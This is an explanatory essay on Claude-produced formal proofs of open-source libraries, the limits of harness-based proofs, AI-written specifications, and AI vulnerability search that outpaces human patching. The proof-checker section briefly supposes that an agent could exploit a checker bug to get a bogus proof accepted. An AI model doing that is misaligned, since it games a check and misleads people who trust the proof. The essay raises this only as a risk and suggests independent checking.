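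Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A typical proof was about 600,000 lines long. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

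The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating system kernel that took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts its proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. The two efforts are not directly comparable, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel matches a full description of its behaviour, whereas most of the new proofs concern crashes in short test programs. The figure of "a few weeks" also measures elapsed time and excludes the cost of running the model. *VeriBase* (2026) notes that generating proofs still costs substantially more than generating code.

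Some of the new proofs go further. Many harnesses compress data, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that such a harness never fails also proves that decompression restores the original data. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published description of its format.

### A proved test program with a bug in its library

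Lim and colleagues use a small example library to show what a proof about a harness can miss. The library lets a program read a stream of data in pieces. In simplified form, its main function is:

```text
read(stream, n):
    if position >= size: return nothing
    if n > size: n = size
    copy n bytes, starting at position
    position = position + n
```

The third line is wrong because it should limit `n` to the bytes that remain, `size - position`. But the harness only opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. The position is 0 when it makes that request, so the incorrect limit equals the correct one and the program never reads past the end of the data. Claude could therefore prove that this harness does not crash on any input under 64 MB.

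Now suppose an application opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at position 40 and ends at position 80, 16 bytes past the end of the stream. The proof is correct, but a program that uses the library as intended can still read someone else's data.

The accounts by Lim and colleagues, EconoTimes and OpenNET together give the boundaries of an OSS-Verify proof:

| | Covered | Not covered |
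|---|---|---|
| Use of the library | The calls that the harness makes | Other functions, or the same functions called differently |
| Input | Anything under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed checks | Wrong results that the harness doesn't check |
| Program | One thread, with all its code in a single file | Several threads, or libraries loaded while the program runs |
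| Machine | A model of RISC-V and Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Other processors and faulty hardware |

The first row matters most. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries and found that the harnesses called an average of 22.1% of a library's public functions. A few small libraries raise that average, and the median was 9.4%. The proofs are stronger than these figures suggest, because harnesses tend to call the functions that read untrusted data, where an attacker would probably start, and those functions run other parts of the library internally. Still, a company that uses functions the harnesses don't call gets no direct assurance about them from the proof.

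Some of the proofs also cover a patched version of the library, so they don't apply to the version people are running until maintainers accept the patch and users install it. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for some programs that Claude couldn't prove correct. Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries, so outsiders can check only about a quarter of the work in full.

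A narrow proof can still save an auditor time. The Ethereum Foundation, discussing a different verification project, points out that even a weaker result with extra assumptions helps security professionals focus on what the proof left out. For the example library, an auditor would skip the single 64-byte read and test repeated reads.

### Can models write the specifications too?

Models have become very good at proving statements someone else has written. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes an agent that proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs. People had already proved these lemmas, so the model may have seen some of the proofs in training. Deciding what to prove now looks harder than proving it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), at the software verification company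 Runtime Verification, reach the same conclusion in *The proof is in the spec*.

Lim and colleagues tried to automate that decision. Their agents read each library's code and documentation, work out which sequences of calls are allowed, and write a harness that can make any of them. For the stream library, this harness can open, read and close in any legal order, so a proof attempt would encounter the double read. The new harnesses covered an average of 89.3% of the public functions, up from 22.1%. The researchers checked them by hand against the documentation and didn't have to rewrite any. They also found new bugs by using the harnesses for ordinary testing.

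This is encouraging, but coverage measures how many functions a harness calls, not whether its rules are right. If an agent wrongly decided that a program may read only once from each stream, coverage would stay the same and the bug would be hidden again. Human review of the harness is supposed to catch such mistakes, but some harnesses would be too long to review properly. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic, for this reason, because each has more than 2,000 public functions.

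They also haven't proved the new harnesses, which they released as challenges for others. To prove something about one fixed sequence of calls, the agent can work through it from start to finish. To cover every sequence, it must find an invariant, a fact that stays true after every allowed call. In the example, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the size, and the faulty third line breaks it. Real libraries need much more complicated invariants.

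An existing program makes specifications easier to write and check. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and automatically generates the statement that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. There is nothing comparable to start from when specifying new behaviour.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) worked from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code and whose behaviour is the closest thing Python has to a full definition. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove facts about the copy. A second agent reviewed the work. By November the project had 4,071 accepted functions, about 16% of the program, and had produced 418 bug reports. Around 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

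However, the proofs apply to the copies, not the originals. If a copy differs from the original in a case that the tests missed, the proof may not hold for the software people actually run. Such differences are rare but do occur. In a related experiment reported by OpenNET, Claude wrote a new program to run part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of CPython's behaviour. The program agreed with the real CPython on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the remaining 850 or so disagreements were all known edge cases.

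So models can write useful specifications when old code or documentation defines the correct behavior, but none of these experiments shows that they can do so for a new feature.

### Correct proofs, faulty software

The `get` function shows how easily a specification can be incomplete. If the specification requires only that `get` never read outside the list, a version that always returns nothing meets it but is useless. A second requirement, that `get` must return item `i` whenever it exists, would rule this version out, but in a large program somebody has to think of every such requirement.

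Sometimes people write down the wrong requirement. OpenClaw's developers could have specified that the assistant obeys only people whose usernames are on the owner's list. An agent could have proved that the Telegram code met this requirement, but the flaw would have remained because usernames can change hands. The proof might even have done harm, because a reviewer who trusted it might have looked elsewhere.

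Other behaviour is hard to specify. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that the closer software gets to its users, the harder it is to define what makes it correct. For example, no formula defines a good settings page, while a database's job is fairly clear. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. He also points out that even seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, turned out to have bugs after close expert review.

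A proof also depends on an accurate description of the machine. RISC-V has a relatively simple set of instructions, but most laptops and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to describe. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. The Signal proofs cover AArch64, which most phones use. All three projects work on compiled programs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate their results, but the physical chip could still behave differently from its description.

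Proof checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of a theorem whose genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Anthropic's 123 libraries used Rocq, so they weren't affected, but an agent trying to finish a proof might find and use a similar bug. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker would make such an exploit much less likely to succeed.

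Finally, proofs go out of date. If a developer changes `get` to accept negative numbers that count from the end of the list, the old proof no longer applies. Proofs about compiled programs may need repair even when only the compiler has changed. *libshrincs* (2026), an account of a small cryptographic library with a machine-checked proof, warns that no such library in real use should depend on one company's model to maintain its proofs. The library's developer hasn't tested whether models that anyone can download could maintain them. A project that merges hundreds of changes a week would have to redo its proofs continually or accept that they describe an old version.

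### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Automated vulnerability search can reduce security debt without a specification. A model reads a program and reports the flaws it finds. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found less than 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026.

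Over six months, Anthropic's models reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software projects. People had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. If those reviews also took six months, the models were finding about 4,800 candidates a month and people were checking about 1,000. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years to check even if the models found nothing new.

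Once a flaw has been checked, maintainers still have to write a fix that doesn't break anything, publish it and get people to install it. The 29,000 and 6,000 figures don't count repaired flaws, so they show how good the search is, not how much security debt has been removed.

Skipping the human check would speed up reporting but leave the checking to maintainers. Anthropic now offers established projects the option of receiving reports straight from the model, and its *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. OpenClaw's maintainers struggled with invalid reports, though better models should produce fewer of them. New projects don't normally qualify for the service, so it excludes much of the software that agents have written from scratch.

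Faster search also helps attackers, who can use similar models. Publishing a fix can increase the risk of attack for a while, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program. If the stream library's maintainers replaced `size` with `size - position`, an attacker would see at once that the old version read too far and could work out how to exploit it.

If a million computers ran the library and half of those still vulnerable installed the fix every 30 days, 125,000 would still be vulnerable after 90 days, and attackers could learn how to exploit the flaw by studying the fix. Keeping the flaw secret until a fix is ready shortens this period of exposure but can't eliminate it. If search turns up ten times as many flaws, people will have ten times as many fixes to install and may fall further behind. Leaving the flaws alone would be riskier, since an attacker might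 use a model to find them first, and nobody would have a fix.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for escaping this race by proving that whole classes of flaws are absent. Galois specialises in formal methods, so it has an interest in this answer. Attempting proofs adds to the backlog at first, as Claude's attempts on the 123 libraries uncovered hundreds more bugs for people to patch. The benefit comes later, because if a project proves that its file reader can't misuse memory and repeats the proof for every release, agents can keep rewriting that code without bringing the flaw back. A bug search that finds nothing doesn't protect against flaws that later changes introduce.
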